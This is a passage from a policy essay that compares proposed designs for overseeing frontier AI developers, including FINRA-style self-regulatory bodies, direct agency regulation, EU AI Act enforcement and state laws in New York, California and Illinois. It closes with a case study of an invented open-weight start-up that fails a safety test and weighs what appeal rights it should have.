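| Certifying models | Yes, while a developer can do business without the certificate | Written reasons and an appeal outside the body |
| Demanding records | Only from members | Agency approval before the demand |
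| Ordering fixes | Only from members | Agency review before the order takes effect, except in emergencies |
| Fining | Only members | A fresh agency review before payment |
| Blocking a release | Hardly ever, because even members risk an antitrust case | An agency decision within days, then a court |

Certification is the hardest of these to classify, because its effect depends on how others use the certificate. If customers treat it as one fact among several, the body can grant or refuse certificates freely. But when gas utilities wouldn't supply users of an unapproved burner, refusing approval was close to banning the product. Certification therefore needs more public supervision as more gatekeepers, such as utilities, rely on it, even if the certifying body doesn't change what it does.

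Members can accept the last four powers by contract. Such contracts are weak, since Northern & Shell escaped the press commission's rulings by leaving, but outsiders haven't signed one at all. For example, a developer with something to hide can refuse to give access to its models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies now grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

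Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, proposes a similar division of powers. Private groups would do research, testing and auditing, and a mixed public-private body might issue provisional certificates or recommend fixes under published criteria. Decisions to compel disclosure, punish a developer or keep it off the market would belong to a federal agency, or take effect only after a quick agency review. If a law made certification a condition of release, refusing a certificate would also require an agency's decision or review.

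### The competing designs

By July 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, according to Axios. All three also favoured a body that could limit access to the most dangerous systems. Since then, people have mostly argued about who should run that body.

Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to deploy in the United States, and the body could also coordinate a slowdown. Only the second stage needs a statute. He doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were reliable enough, or where a developer that failed them could appeal.

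In June, Google had published its own plan for a body it called a "FARO", also modeled on FINRA. Thomas complains that the proposals for such bodies all include setting standards but don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer contested a result.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third version. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan. Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, would help AI companies set the standards. The plan's funding, tests and exact role for the SEC were unclear. By September, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), the Treasury's plan would have the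 body report to a Treasury official instead.

Mark Thomas has published the most detailed design. In April he wanted Congress to recognise the Frontier Model Forum as a supervised SRO, give every member a board seat and let the forum suspend models itself. By July he had changed much of this. Members would elect the industry's directors, and an expanded CAISI would supervise the body. The SRO would handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model, while CAISI would normally handle long suspensions and large fines. This division is safer under the constitutional rulings on private enforcement, and fairer to a developer whose rivals sit on the board.

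Frazier would split the job among several private bodies. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. A model built only to find software flaws wouldn't have to pass biology tests, and each agency already employs people who understand its subject. However, a general-purpose model might have to satisfy all of the bodies. Developers might also shop around for the most lenient one, which Frazier would address with a common minimum standard set by CAISI.

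Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, distrusts any federal supervisor. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the heads of nearly all independent agencies. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Gadinis concludes that an AI agency would do whatever the president wanted, so he proposes an independent board modeled on international accounting.

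An association of accountants began writing international accounting standards in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the standards until the association reformed, and in 2001 a board of full-time members with no company ties took over. Since 2009, public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards.

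This is a good way to write standards, but they would still need public authority to bind unwilling companies. Accounting standards bind such companies because governments adopt them. If Congress made an AI board's standards compulsory, the private nondelegation doctrine would probably require that an agency have the power to reject them, and the president could dismiss that agency's head. Gadinis's board would work best where developers, investors or foreign governments chose to follow its standards.

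The last option is for an agency to regulate directly, without a private body. According to Gadinis, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet department exists. Thomas admits that Congress could give an agency every advantage of an SRO, including industry money and the freedom to pay engineers $1 million a year. He doesn't think it would, because it has repeatedly given those advantages to SROs and never to a direct regulator. That prediction is fair, but it isn't evidence that an SRO would protect outsiders better.

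As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these designs. The administration has the voluntary White House Accord, and the companies have their plan for SAFA.

### How the designs differ for an outsider

In the table, the Gadinis row describes the accounting system he wants to copy. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, is the example of direct regulation. Google's FARO follows FINRA's general structure, and the Bessent plan left most of these questions open.

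| | Who sets the threshold | Who sits on the board | Who pays | Who can rewrite rules | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The body itself | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Not stated | Not stated |
| Thomas | The supervising agency | An independent majority, plus directors elected by developers | Sellers of computing power | The agency, within limits | The board, the agency, then a federal court |
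| Frazier | CAISI | Not stated | Not stated | Each body, above a federal minimum | An agency, then a federal court |
| Gadinis | Each country's law | Full-time members with no company ties | A separate foundation | The board, though governments choose whether to adopt its rules | National regulators and courts |
| EU AI Office | EU law, which the Commission can update | No board, because it is a public office | The EU budget | EU lawmakers and the Commission | EU courts |

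Thomas would have independent directors outnumber industry directors by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) But a new director would need majority support from both groups. Thomas thinks this would produce independent directors whom the industry respects. It would also let industry directors veto anyone they expected to be tough on them. A public official should be able to fill a seat if the two groups can't agree.

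Funding is another weak point. The Council on Foreign Relations compares company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. It wants companies to fund shared testing equipment, but only non-industry money to fund decisions about what counts as safe. Thomas's levy on computing power also reduces the influence of any single developer, though Google both sells computing power and builds models.

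Thomas would let the supervisor ask the SRO for a rule by a fixed date, as FERC can, and also write the rule itself if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one. To stop a president from abusing this power, Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could make rules, require it to give reasons and allow court challenges. These limits matter as much to companies outside the SRO as the power itself, because a politicised supervisor could target non-members too.

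### The 10^26 threshold

Thomas would begin with every developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 58 days to perform 10^26. In July 2026, only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold.

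A developer can work out before training whether it will cross this line, and an agency can check the answer against computing records. But the number measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. A smaller model trained on virus data falls far below the line, yet is more dangerous than a general chatbot that might exceed it. Thomas therefore wants the agency to move eventually to a test of capabilities and, until then, to be able to designate a company that has plainly arranged its affairs to escape the rules.

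The existing companies shouldn't control the threshold, because it determines who bears the costs of the rules and who gets to vote on them. They could gain by lowering it, which would make smaller rivals pay for the same sixty days of testing, or by raising it, which would take away those rivals' votes even though cloud hosts might still apply the rules to them.

Hassabis would let the body choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and SAFA's organisers plan the same. Their best argument is that an agency might be too slow, since Hassabis wants to update the benchmarks perhaps every quarter. But the body's engineers could propose each change, and the agency could accept or reject it within a few weeks.

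### What happens to a company that refuses Europe's code

The EU's AI Act takes a middle way between voluntary and compulsory standards. Since August 2025 it has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet these duties. Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code, but those that sign can use it to show that they comply, while those that refuse must show compliance another way.

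Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

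If Kaplan was right, the code included requirements that legislators had never approved, and Meta had a good reason to want another way to comply, which the Act provides. But Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission said companies that didn't sign could expect more scrutiny. Some extra questions are reasonable, because the Commission knows less about how a non-signatory manages risk. If it used inspections to punish companies for not signing, the code would in effect be mandatory.

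The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Office can also require a developer to take a model off the market.

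The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine seems to have followed yet, and the procedure for fines was still in draft in October. Under the draft, developers would see the evidence in a case only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026). This protects other companies' secrets, but it should worry outsiders because the accused company's own engineers may be the people best able to spot a mistake in a test.

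### The state laws

California and New York both place their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model that leads to injury or death. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public won't see them.

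New York opened registration on November 10, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Lawmakers originally set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

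Illinois goes further on audits. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year starting in 2027, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). All these laws could face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

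#### California's private verifiers

California has also begun to license the auditors. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". These are private auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI models. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

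An early, much more powerful version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model hurt somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have rewarded developers for joining, but made it harder for victims who had no part in choosing the certifier to win their cases.

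Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a verifier, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This leaves courts free to rule as Judge Hand did in the tugboat case, but it also gives a careless developer little reason to submit to an audit. Thomas criticized the bill on the same grounds in April, arguing that a voluntary scheme can't stop competitors from cutting corners.

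A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a patchwork of state standards.

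SAFA also wants to qualify auditors, and the two laws could give companies outside it an alternative. A developer that distrusted SAFA's list could choose an auditor from California's, and a customer would have some reason to accept the result. But California may not have verifiers before 2028, and SAFA could publish its list in early 2027, so customers and insurers may already be used to SAFA's list by the time California's is available.

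### A small developer fails the test

Fernhill is an invented start-up with 90 employees. It has spent most of its investors' money training an open-weight model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue is $40 million a year: $24 million from customers who use its models through cloud hosts, $6 million from federal agencies, and $10 million from companies that run their own copies and pay for support. Under New York law, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one.

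Fernhill lets a private safety body test the new model, although Fernhill isn't a member. The testers remove the model's refusals, as any user could, and conclude that the model gives useful help with making a pathogen. They refuse to certify it. Fernhill replies that the answers only repeat what is in textbooks.

**The body publishes the result.** Fernhill releases the model anyway and loses a few nervous customers, worth perhaps $3 million a year. The body needs no special authority to publish. It should show Fernhill the report first and print its reply. The answers about pathogens have to stay secret, so an independent biologist should read them and say whether Fernhill's objections have merit. If the report is false, or if rivals rigged the test, Fernhill can sue.

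**Cloud hosts refuse to run the model.** Fernhill could now lose $24 million, more than half its revenue, yet people who have already downloaded the model can keep using it. A single host can refuse under its own contract, but hosts that agree to refuse together risk an illegal boycott unless Congress has exempted them. The exemption should require a public official to confirm the danger within about three days and hear Fernhill's appeal within two weeks. Fernhill has cash for four months, so a slower appeal would help it little.

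**If government buyers require the certificate**, Fernhill directly loses $6 million, plus sales to contractors that build its model into their own products. Federal agencies can require the certificate under their existing power to decide what they buy. But a public agency should first invite comments and openly adopt the standard. Buyers should also accept equally good evidence from another tester, much as the EU lets developers comply without signing its code. Fernhill also needs to be able to appeal the refusal to CAISI, because a complaint about the tender wouldn't settle whether the test was right.

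If a statute forbids release without a certificate, Fernhill can't sell the new model to anyone and may lose its investment. Only a legislature can authorize such a ban. The private body could supply the evidence, but the agency should issue the order, state the danger it found and say what result would satisfy it. It should then let Fernhill choose the method, such as retraining the model without the virus data.

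Appeals are harder for Fernhill than for a closed developer. Frazier suggests that Congress decide whether a model may stay in use under temporary safeguards while its developer appeals. This could work for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw if it loses the appeal. But once Fernhill publishes its files, nobody can recall them, so the ban has to stay in force during the appeal.

The law should therefore give Fernhill a very fast appeal. The agency might have ten days to review the order and a court another thirty. If the agency misses its deadline, the ban could end automatically, but then a dangerous model might get out because an official was slow. It would be better to let a judge extend the ban once, for a short period, if the agency shows real evidence of danger. (Fernhill might also argue that publishing a model is protected speech, which would need a court's answer of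 its own.)

### What a federal statute should add

A good federal law would let the agency set the threshold and make every compulsory decision in Fernhill's case, while leaving most of the testing to private experts. It should also deal with several problems that the proposals mention briefly or not at all.

- **Rights for non-members.** Any company that a decision directly harms should be able to appeal, and anyone should be able to comment on a draft rule, including people who worry that the rule is too weak.

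- **Money for the supervisor.** Part of Thomas's levy should go to the supervisor, so that it doesn't depend on Congress for the engineers it needs to check the body's work.

- **Limited antitrust protection.** The exemption should cover actions the agency has approved, and end if the companies go beyond them. A general exemption for "safety" would let competitors exclude Fernhill first and explain themselves later.

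- **Rules for replacing the body.** Thomas would let the agency step in when the body fails to write an adequate rule. The statute should also say who takes over the body's tests and records if it loses its recognition, because otherwise the agency may put up with a bad regulator to avoid having none.

Congress would also have to decide what happens to the state laws. Thomas sees a possible bargain in which companies that want a single national standard accept enforceable rules in exchange. The statute should override a state requirement only once a federal rule on the same subject is in force. Otherwise, if Congress cancelled New York's incident-reporting requirement in 2027 and the federal body took until 2029 to write its own, the public would have less protection in the meantime.
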